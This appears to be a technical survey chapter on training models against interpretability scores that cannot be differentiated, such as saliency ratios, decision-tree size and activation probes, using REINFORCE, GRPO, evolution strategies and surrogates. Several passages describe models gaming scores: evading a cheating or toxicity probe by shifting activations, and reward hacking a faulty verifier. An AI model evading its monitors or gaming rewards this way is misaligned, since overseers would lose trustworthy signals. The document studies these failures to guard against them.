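# Training models against interpretability scores that cannot be differentiated

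## What it means to train against an interpretability score

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by computing numbers layer by layer. The numbers in between are called activations. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient of the loss, which is found with calculus, gives how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly on its own. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

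Since the loss measures only outputs, a network can reach a low loss by learning a rule that nobody wanted. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a case in which models trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on such a model to decide who needed care would have put those patients in danger.

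Interpretability is the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, and many of its methods produce numbers. Researchers mostly use these numbers to inspect a finished model, but some train the model to improve its number. A number used this way is an *interpretability score*. Often the score has no usable gradient, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply.

### Three kinds of score

An *attribution* estimates how much each input or reasoning step contributed to an output. An attribution drawn over an image or a text is called a saliency map. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns such a map into a score for models that answer questions about pictures. Each picture comes with a box around the region that matters for the question, and the score is the fraction of the picture's total saliency that falls inside the box.

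Other scores describe structure. A *circuit* is the set of units and connections in a network that carries out a particular computation. One can sort the units into groups and calculate the share of connections that stay within a group. A high share means that the network splits into modules, which a person can study one at a time. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) instead measures simplicity by fitting a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, to the network's answers and counting the average number of questions needed to reach an answer. Because the tree copies the network's behaviour and not its circuit, it may have little in common with the actual connections.

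A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, trains probes to estimate the probability that a language model has properly corrected or withdrawn a false claim, and uses that probability as the score.

Whatever the kind, the training objective has the same general form:

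$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, S(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $S$ is the score, written so that lower is better. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much task performance the trainer will give up for a better score. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and receives rewards, the score is written so that higher is better, and the trainer maximizes the task reward plus $\lambda$ times the score.

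### The score and the property it stands for

An interpretability score is a proxy for a *target property*. A high saliency ratio is meant to indicate that the model bases its answer on the relevant part of the picture, a short tree that a person can follow the rule, and a probe reading, perhaps, that the model is honest. Training acts only on the score, so a model can *game the score* by raising it without gaining the target property. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

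An interpretability score can be a poor measure of the property it stands for even before any model is trained against it. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, trained 500 decision trees for each of three datasets and ranked them by four common stand-ins for readability, such as the number of nodes and the number of input features used. The best tree by one measure could rank far down by another. They then searched for the trees whose answers people could predict fastest. The search settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths for data about mushrooms, and on a tree with few features for census data. A single measure chosen in advance would probably have worked well for readers on one dataset and badly on the other. In simulations, they also found that the right measure, calculated on a small sample of inputs, can work better than the wrong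 measure calculated accurately. This is a reason to accept a noisy score if it tracks the target property more closely.

Training against a score can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to the target property. Several methods train question-answering models to match human maps of where to look in a picture, which raises the models' accuracy. But *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, which Quintin includes in a roundup of papers on explanation-guided training, found that random maps help about as much. The extra loss term seems to have worked by keeping the models from overfitting to the wording of the questions. *VisFIS*, a later paper in the roundup, found that human maps can do better than random ones, provided the attribution method reflects what the model computes. Without a random-map control, a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a saliency score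 worked as intended.

A score that is very accurate at first can fail once it is used in training. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small language model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. A simple probe on the model's activations identified correct solutions almost perfectly. When Yeung and Ramaswamy added the same probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

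### Scores that gradient descent can use directly

Some explanation scores need no special machinery. In 2017 Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built one from the input gradient, an attribution that measures how much the output changes when one input value, say the brightness of a pixel, changes slightly. A person marks the inputs that ought not to matter, and the loss penalizes sensitivity to them:

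$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}$$

In this formula, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. $A_{nd}$ is 1 where a person has marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 elsewhere. (The full loss also has a small penalty on large parameters.) The large bracket contains a derivative with respect to the input $x_{nd}$. That derivative is a function of the parameters, so software can differentiate it again and run gradient descent as usual.

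The main experiment used a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a small gray square in a corner of every image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network with no explanation penalty reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary MNIST. With a penalty on the squares, test accuracy returned to the ordinary MNIST level. This is good evidence about the target property, because randomizing the squares directly checks whether the network relies on them, without using the input gradient.

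Trainers normally choose a weight like $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data with the same telltale squares would favour a network that relies on them. The paper's advice is to raise $\lambda$ until the two terms are about equal in size, which meant $\lambda = 1000$ in most of the experiments. A value ten times too large or too small did little harm. With a far larger $\lambda$, the weighted term overwhelmed the task loss, and the network did no better than guessing.

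Input gradients have limits as explanations. They can shrink to zero when an example lies far from the boundary between classes, even if the input matters a great deal, and people find it hard to say which individual pixels should count. But they were far faster to compute than the main alternative, LIME, which perturbs an input many times, reruns the model each time and fits a simple model to the results. On the doctored digits, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation on a laptop, and the input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At LIME's speed, explaining MNIST's 60,000 training images once would take more than a day.

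### Why the gradient is missing or unused

Four things can keep a trainer from using the gradient of a score, and one case often involves several of them.

Sampled text is the most common obstacle to differentiating a score with language models. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one. A small change in a parameter changes the probabilities smoothly, but the drawn token either stays the same or jumps to a different one. When it jumps, any score that depends on the finished text jumps too. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its sampled explanation mentions a factor that changed its answer, or leaves out a factor that did not.

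The procedure that calculates the same reward also has a discontinuous step. Suppose the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Cheah and colleagues insert the word "secretly", rerun the model and check whether the answer flips, perhaps from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". Influence is 1 if it flips and 0 otherwise. The value is constant between flips, so it provides no gradient to train on. Fitting a decision tree causes a similar problem because a small change in the network either leaves the tree unchanged or abruptly rearranges it. Wu and colleagues got around this with a surrogate, a second network that predicts the length of the tree's paths and does have a gradient.

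Sometimes the score comes from people. Lage and colleagues timed people as they worked out what a model would predict, and no formula relates those times to the model's parameters. Each evaluation required a user study. To run fewer studies, they first collected accurate models without human help, then tested models over ten rounds, using a statistical model of the earlier results to choose the next candidate. In a pilot on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, participants differed too much for the method to be worth its cost. Results were more consistent with a small group of machine-learning researchers who each evaluated every model.

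Finally, the gradient may exist and the trainer may leave it out. This happens mostly with probes. A typical probe takes a weighted sum of activations and passes it through a smooth curve, so it is differentiable in the activations. The break usually lies at the sampled tokens. Let the *policy* $\pi_\theta$ be the model seen as a distribution over outputs, let a *rollout* $y$ be one output sampled from it, and let $s(y,\theta)$ be the probe's reading of the model's activations on that output. The gradient of the average score is then

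$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[s(y,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{change which text is likely}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s(y,\theta)\big]}_{\text{change the activations on given text}}$$

Methods such as REINFORCE estimate the text term from samples, using only the value of the score. Computing the activation term requires a gradient through the probe, and a trainer who treats the probe's score as a plain reward drops this term. Prasad and colleagues run their probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which removes the activation term entirely because training cannot change the activations on a given text. Gong and colleagues' saliency ratio does have an activation term, since they calculate it from the model's attention weights, but their training uses only the ratio's value.

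The essay *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* uses an example about cheating to argue against training through a probe's gradient, even when one is available. Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 rollouts as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so rewarding them mostly rewards honesty. If the model is instead trained with a gradient that runs through the probe, the easiest way to lower the probe's score is to shift the activations slightly and keep cheating.

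I think the argument is plausible but incomplete, because an undetected cheat also earns the task reward, which an honest attempt often misses. Suppose half of 1,000 rollouts are cheats that always pass the task, and the honest attempts pass 10% of the time. Even a very good probe that misses only 2% of cheats would leave 10 undetected. Those 10 cheats and 50 honest rollouts would earn full reward, so one in six of the rollouts with full reward would be a cheat.

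Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a toxicity probe to train Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on toxic online comments, added the probe's reading to the loss, and let the gradient flow through the frozen probe. In the second, the probe only ranked text. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, the probe picked the least and most toxic, and the model trained to prefer the least toxic. Ranking cut the share of toxic answers from 23% to 14%. With the probe in the loss, the share rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% for the same training without the probe. The probe also became slightly worse at telling toxic from harmless text in that set-up, which Wehner and Fritz take as a sign of partial evasion, though newly trained probes worked about as well as before. They ran each version once and tested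 on 100 prompts, so the gap between 35% and 38% is three answers. The two set-ups also used different training text, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the gradient.

### Noise, cost and gaming

Any attempt to train this way can be evaluated by asking how noisy the training signal is, how many resources the training takes, and whether the score improved without the model becoming more interpretable.

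Noise has several sources. Cheah and colleagues' reward for a single example is either 0 or 1, and the faithfulness of a model's explanations can be measured only as a correlation over a whole dataset. Training runs also differ by chance, so *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) repeats every run with 10 random seeds, which takes ten times as much compute.

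Scores vary enormously in the time and effort they take to obtain. In *hacktrace* (2026), which penalizes cheating on coding problems, reading the probe takes 0.06 seconds of a training step that lasts about 106 seconds. Lage and colleagues had to recruit people to obtain theirs. Even with a score that is quick to obtain, training can take a lot of compute if the trainer needs many samples to find out which way to move the parameters.

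Gaming is the hardest to rule out. Training can raise the score whether or not the target property improves, so researchers need a check that does not depend on the score. Cheah and colleagues checked whether explanations had become suspiciously short or had begun to copy the prompt, two ways to earn the reward without explaining anything. Wehner and Fritz trained new probes after the model had been trained and measured toxicity with a separate text classifier. Even so, they could not tell whether the model trained on the probe's rankings had stopped forming toxic answers internally or had only stopped outputting them.

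## Optimizing without a gradient: variance and cost

A trainer who can compute a score but not its gradient can estimate the gradient by trial and error. REINFORCE and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods, do this by scoring sampled outputs, while evolution strategies score the model after small random changes to its parameters. Either way the estimate is noisy, and reducing the noise takes more evaluations of the score. A differentiable surrogate for the score avoids most of the noise but introduces a systematic error, which more evaluations may not remove.

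### REINFORCE

Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the policy produces output $y$, and let $s(y)$ be that output's score. Assume for now that the score of a given output does not depend on the parameters. The average score is a sum over all possible outputs, and only the probabilities in it depend on $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_y s(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$$

Nobody can go through every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples:

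$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, s(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The trainer samples some outputs, scores them, and multiplies each score by the gradient of that output's log-probability. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, provides the log-probability gradient. The score is used only as a number, so it can come from a decision tree, a second run of the model or a time measured by hand. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992. *Adjoint Monte Carlo Method* (2024) lists "likelihood ratio method" and "score function method" as other names for it, where "score function" means $\nabla\log\pi$, not an interpretability score.

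If a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the score also depends directly on $\theta$ through those activations. REINFORCE omits this term of the gradient, however many samples the trainer takes. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman et al., 2015) gives a general method for computations that mix random and deterministic steps, and it includes such terms, provided the functions involved are differentiable where the method requires it.

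In the extreme case, the score depends only on the network's parameters, as a measure of modularity would. Every sampled output then gets the same score, so REINFORCE's gradient estimate averages to exactly zero, and optimizing the score requires a different method.

### What a baseline does

Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from every score leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1:

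$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The baseline can differ between prompts, as long as it does not depend on the output it is compared with. The baseline changes the variance, often by a lot.

Suppose a model explains its answers and mentions a factor with probability $p = 0.2$. It receives a reward of 1 if it mentions the factor and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be a sigmoid of a single parameter $\theta$, so $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of the sampled outcome's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is then $1-p = 0.8$ when the model mentions the factor and $-p = -0.2$ when it does not.

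Without a baseline, a sample contributes $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$ a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.16 and the variance is $0.2 \times 0.8^2 - 0.16^2 = 0.1024$. The standard error, the typical error of an average over $n$ samples, is $\sqrt{0.1024/n}$. It falls to a tenth of the mean at 400 samples.

Subtracting the average reward, 0.2, from each reward makes a mention contribute $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and an omission contribute $(-0.2)\times(-0.2) = 0.04$. The mean is still 0.16, but the variance falls to 0.0576, so 225 samples are enough.

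An unreliable measurement does more harm than a missing baseline. If 20% of rewards flip at random, the average reward for a mention falls from 1 to 0.8, and the average for an omission rises from 0 to 0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6, and the mean gradient shrinks in proportion.

| Set-up | Mean gradient | Variance | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.16 | 0.1024 | 400 |
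| Baseline 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0576 | 225 |
| 20% of rewards flipped, no baseline | 0.096 | 0.0996 | about 1,080 |
| 20% of rewards flipped, baseline 0.32 | 0.096 | 0.0463 | about 500 |

The variance hardly moves when rewards flip. The extra samples make up for a weaker signal, which still points the right way.

The average reward is a convenient baseline but not the best one. In this example, a baseline of 0.8 makes both outcomes contribute 0.16, so a single sample gives the exact gradient. This works only because the example has two outcomes and one parameter. Real training also rarely needs the error at each step to be as low as 10%, since errors partly cancel over many small steps. Still, these numbers are for one parameter and one prompt, and they matter a great deal if each evaluation involves a person or several reruns of a large model.

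### GRPO

Prompts differ in difficulty, so a single baseline for all of them works badly. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network to predict the reward. Shao and colleagues dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The trainer samples $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

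$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

The advantage $A_i$ replaces the score used in REINFORCE, and the small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. GRPO also limits how much credit a rollout can earn for a large change in its probability, as described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). A common addition is a KL penalty, which penalizes moving the output distribution away from that of a reference model.

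The mean in this formula includes $r_i$ itself, so it is not strictly a valid baseline. This multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, or 15/16 for a group of 16, but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it shifts weight toward prompts where nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all succeed. If one rollout out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, whereas if eight succeed, each of them gets 1. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares with the original, omits the division, so a successful rollout gets 0.94 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

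When all rewards in a GRPO group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. With a success rate of 5%, about 44% of groups of 16 contain only failures ($0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$). Groups of 64 would cut this to about 4%, but would require four times as many rollouts per prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that trainers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because a reward is informative only relative to the others in its group. This is a practical obstacle for training on an interpretability score, since GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce if the model almost never names the factor behind its answer.

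### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) make several copies of the model, add random noise to each copy's parameters, score the copies, and move the original toward those that scored well. One can derive ES from REINFORCE by treating the parameters as the sampled variable.

Let $J(\theta)$ be the score of a model with parameters $\theta$, and draw a noise vector $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution. The perturbed parameters $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon$ then follow a normal distribution centred on $\theta$, and the gradient of its log-density with respect to $\theta$ is $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Putting this into the REINFORCE identity gives

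$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

The left side is the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average score of models close to the current one. This gradient exists even if $J$ itself jumps. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al., 2025) proves that the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters $d$ grows, provided $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$. The proof covers a broad class of scores, including some with jumps.

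ES scores each copy on its own parameters and activations, so it omits no term. This makes it suitable for scores of a whole network, such as modularity. It is a drawback when the score comes from a probe, because ES also rewards parameter changes that shift the activations without changing the text, unless the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model.

How noisy is the estimate? Suppose the score is linear with gradient $g$, and the trainer evaluates each noise vector with both signs, so that the constant part of the score cancels. One pair of evaluations gives the estimate $(g\cdot\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$. Its mean is $g$, and its squared length averages $(d+2)|g|^2$. Subtracting the squared length of the mean and averaging over $n$ independent noise vectors leaves a total variance of

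$$\frac{(d+1)\,|g|^2}{n}$$

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove a more general version of this result. For an error of 10% of the gradient's length, the number of noise vectors $n$ must be about $100\,d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need 700 billion noise vectors for each update.

### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

ES has worked on language models, even though the arithmetic above implies it should be useless for them. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used 30 perturbations per update, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks a thousand times smaller. Each perturbed copy always chose its most probable token, so differences in reward came only from the parameters. On the arithmetic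 puzzle Countdown, ES raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the better of two GRPO set-ups and 20.1% for PPO.

ES does not beat GRPO as clearly in other studies. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports 78.6% on Countdown with ES and 74.5% with GRPO, both starting from Qwen3-4B. Their settings imply 1.8 million generated answers for ES (300 updates with 30 copies and 200 prompts) and 32,000 for GRPO (20 passes over the same prompts with eight rollouts each). *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports averages on four held-out benchmarks of 45.6% with GRPO and 44.0% with ES, starting from 42.9%. ES therefore works with tiny populations, but whether it is better or needs less compute than GRPO depends on the set-up.

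Part of the explanation is that the variance formula adds up the error in every direction, and nearly all of that error is perpendicular to the gradient. The part along the gradient has a variance of only $2|g|^2/n$, however many parameters there are. With 30 noise vectors, its error is about 26% of the gradient's length, which is small enough to be usable. The other $d-1$ directions account for the rest of the total, so whether ES works depends on how much harm the motion in those directions does.

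Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, worked this out for a score surface with a slope $g$ and a downward curvature $Q$. In their model, the expected gain from one update with step size $\alpha$ and $N$ perturbations is roughly

$$\alpha\,|g|\,c \;-\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}(Q)$$

The factor $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the measured score gets noisier. The second term is the reduction in gain caused by movement in irrelevant directions. It depends on the total curvature $\operatorname{tr}(Q)$, to which flat directions add nothing. Once $N$ is large enough to make this term small, more perturbations barely help. On a small Sudoku task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the measured gain per update levelled off at about 30 perturbations. Each update in that experiment is estimated to move the model about 15,000 times as far in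 irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

This agrees with an earlier hypothesis in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) that only a few directions have much curvature and that their number does not grow in proportion to model size. The paper tested this by perturbing models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recording the best improvement among $N$ tries. On three benchmarks, the best improvement levelled off at around 30 to 40 tries, and larger models did not need more. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) also favours this picture and cites work in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks with changes to just 13 parameters.

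The accounts differ on whether any of the perturbed copies must be better than the original. Liang and colleagues attribute progress to the chance that a perturbation is an improvement. Dailey and colleagues found that for much of a training run all 30 copies did worse than the original, yet the weighted average of their perturbations improved it. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. Subtracting the average score removes that shared loss, much as a baseline would, leaving the differences due to the slope.

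Two of their checks support this. Following only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to a normal step, improved the model more slowly than following the weighted average. Perturbations small enough to produce some better copies also slowed training, because noise in the measured score obscured the differences between copies. The best-of-$N$ curves are therefore informative about the landscape but probably do not describe how ES makes progress.

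Some of the apparent need for 30 may come from the software. With a right-or-wrong reward, the two copies in a pair often get the same number of answers right, and the pair then carries no signal, much like an empty group in GRPO. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) measured this for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16 questions per batch. About 19% of pairs tied, so two pairs would both tie only 3.6% of the time. Training with two pairs still collapsed, because the software divided by the standard deviation. With only two numbers, that division gives the same result whether the gap between them is large or tiny. Without it, accuracy on grade-school math problems rose to about 55%. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did not collapse on those problems, but it did not improve either.

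A coarse score can also make training less effective. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 66 billion parameters using MeZO, a method that needs only two evaluations per update. They mostly optimized the usual smooth loss, and needed many more steps than ordinary fine-tuning (20,000 against 625 in the larger experiments). When they optimized accuracy directly, the model reached 68.6% on a question-classification task, compared with 94.3% when they used the smooth loss. On some other tasks the two results were nearly equal. An interpretability score that only takes the values 0 and 1 may have the same problem.

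This sideways motion can affect the model's other abilities. Hoy and colleagues showed that ES moves a model through parameter space almost exactly like a random walk, with an expected squared distance of $\alpha^2 T d/N$ after $T$ updates. For their first task, the formula predicts a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. GRPO moved the model by 1.0. After training on four tasks in a row, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also reports significant forgetting and much larger updates than with GRPO.

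*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct ES ineffective and unstable for large language models, because random perturbations are nearly at right angles to the useful direction. The geometric claim is correct, and the drift is a real problem, but "ineffective" is hard to reconcile with the accuracies that Qiu, Hoy and their colleagues measured. The paper proposes searching only a small space built from directions already known to lower the loss, which may still be a good remedy.

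These experiments all rewarded correct or short answers rather than interpretability, and most started from pretrained models that already had some ability. The number of directions that matter could be much larger for an interpretability score such as modularity. The drift is also more worrying here than it is for accuracy, because moving in a direction that barely affects task performance can still change the activations, and a probe fitted before training might then give wrong results.

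There is some evidence that ES may be less prone to gaming than GRPO. Qiu and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for short answers. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when it had a weak KL penalty or none, but ES did not, even without a penalty. They suggest that ES favours a trick only if it works across many perturbed versions of the model. This would be valuable if it held for interpretability scores, but the evidence comes from one model and one simple reward. They also propose using ES to train on a model's internal behaviour, such as its confidence, and argue that reinforcement learning cannot do this. That claim is too strong, since any update to the parameters can change the internals.

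### Memory and speed

The clearest advantage of ES is that it uses less memory. Backpropagation has to store activations and gradients, and common optimizers also store a history of past gradients. ES only runs the model. It doesn't need to store the noise, because restarting the random number generator from the same seed reproduces it. Malladi and colleagues used a method of this kind, MeZO, to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model with about a twelfth of the memory of ordinary fine-tuning. *Sparse MeZO* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA takes an average of 128 GB with full fine-tuning, 22 GB with LoRA (which trains a small set of added parameters), and 14.6 GB with MeZO.

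But generating noise for every parameter of every copy is slow. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin random matrices. In the thinnest case, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this raises the variance by only 0.098%. It also introduces some bias, which vanishes for quadratic scores, but they construct a score for which the method moves away from the optimum.

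Their variant evaluates each noise vector once and compares its score with the average score of the others, which again serves as a baseline. This leaves time for more noise vectors or more updates. Across 14 settings with equal training time, the variant did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none.

### Surrogates

A surrogate is a smooth model that predicts the score. The trainer evaluates the true score on some networks or outputs, fits the surrogate to the results, and then follows the surrogate's gradient, which takes little computation. Wu and colleagues did this with the path length of decision trees. If the surrogate takes the network's parameters as input, the trainer can use its gradient to update them directly. If it takes sampled text, the trainer still has to deal with the sampling step, which is not differentiable.

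A surrogate's error is mainly bias. Suppose the true score depends on one number $x$ as $2x - x^2$, which peaks at $x = 1$. A straight line fitted to values of $x$ between 0 and 0.5 has a slope of 1.5 and fits well in that range, but gradient ascent on the line keeps increasing $x$ past the peak. At $x = 2$, the surrogate predicts a score of about 3.04, while the true score has fallen back to 0. More measurements between 0 and 0.5 would not change the slope. Correcting it takes measurements at the values of $x$ that training has reached, so trainers need to refit the surrogate as the model changes and occasionally evaluate the true score.

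Optimization pushes the model toward this kind of error, whereas random errors average out. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how fast this can happen, using a faulty automatic checker instead of a learned surrogate. At the start, the checker accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, and only 30.5% were correct. After GRPO training on 320 sampled responses, it accepted 99.4%, and 2.2% were correct. The same thing happened in all five repetitions. More than half of the starting model's accepted answers were already wrong, which made this easy by giving GRPO many errors to reinforce. In the worked example above, by contrast, flipping a fifth of the rewards at random weakened the gradient but never reversed it.

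### Selecting and relabeling samples

Perhaps the simplest approach is to sample many outputs, score them and fine-tune the model on the good ones. *DeepSeekMath* discusses one such method, rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in the same framework as GRPO. The trainer can generate and score all the outputs before running ordinary fine-tuning, which helps when the score is slow to compute.

Selection is closely related to REINFORCE. In the worked example, the trainer would keep the fifth of explanations that mention the factor. Each contributes a log-probability gradient of 0.8, which is the REINFORCE gradient of 0.16 divided by the success rate of 0.2. The first step is therefore a rescaled REINFORCE step without a baseline. Later steps differ because the samples come from an earlier version of the model. If the trainer continues on the same examples, the probability of a mention approaches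 1, and the model also learns whatever else the kept explanations have in common, including any trick that earned many of them their score.

Discarding four fifths of the samples also wastes most of the scoring. Relabeling uses the discarded samples. Suppose an explanation doesn't mention the word "secretly", but a test shows that inserting the word flipped the answer. The trainer can correct the explanation to name the word, then fine-tune the model on the corrected text. CREDIT, a method for training explanations, includes this kind of relabeled fine-tuning. It gives the model useful examples even of behaviour it never shows by itself. But the corrected text may be unlike anything the model would have written, and its accuracy depends on the test used to correct it.

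### Making the choice differentiable

Sometimes the only obstacle to differentiation is a discrete choice inside the network, such as whether to keep or drop a word. A continuous relaxation replaces the choice between 0 and 1 with a value in between, so that gradients can flow. Such methods often write the random choice as a smooth function of separate random noise, which makes them an approximate form of what *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) calls the pathwise estimator. Relaxations are a common alternative to REINFORCE for selecting words. They usually have low variance, but the network trains on partially kept words, which never occur when it is used.

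A straight-through estimate uses the hard choice to compute the output but treats the choice as smooth when computing the gradient. Its accuracy can depend on an arbitrary detail of how the score is written. Let $a$ be 1 if the model in the worked example mentions the factor and 0 if not. Scores of $a$ and $a^2$ are then identical, because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, so both have a true gradient of 0.16. The straight-through estimate is exactly right for $a$, but for $a^2$, whose slope is $2a$, it averages $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.16 = 0.064$. The two estimates differ because they use the slope of the score between 0 and 1, where no real output lies.

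Both techniques need a score that is differentiable once the choice is smooth, so they don't work when the score comes from a fitted decision tree or a human rating.

| Method | Score evaluations per update | Memory | Bias | Variance | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline | One per rollout | Ordinary training | None, unless the score reads the live model | High | Scores of single outputs |
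| GRPO | One per rollout, with groups of 8 to 30 in the studies above | Ordinary training, plus a reference model if there is a KL penalty | Changes the weight of prompts; can omit the same term as REINFORCE | Lower than without a baseline, but groups with equal rewards are wasted | Output scores that vary within a group |
| Evolution strategies | About 30 copies, each on a batch of prompts; one per copy for a whole-network score | Close to running the model | Follows a smoothed score | Very high in total, modest along the gradient | Whole-network scores; tight memory |
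| Surrogate | None between refits | Ordinary training plus the surrogate | Large wherever the surrogate is wrong | Low | Slow scores that change smoothly |
| Selection or relabeling | Many in advance, then none | Ordinary fine-tuning | Copies errors in the score; samples go out of date | Moderate | Slow scores computed in advance; rare behaviour, if relabeled |
| Relaxation or straight-through | One, with a gradient | Ordinary training | Yes, of unknown size | Low | Discrete choices inside a network with a differentiable score |

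## Decision-tree size, optimized through a learned surrogate

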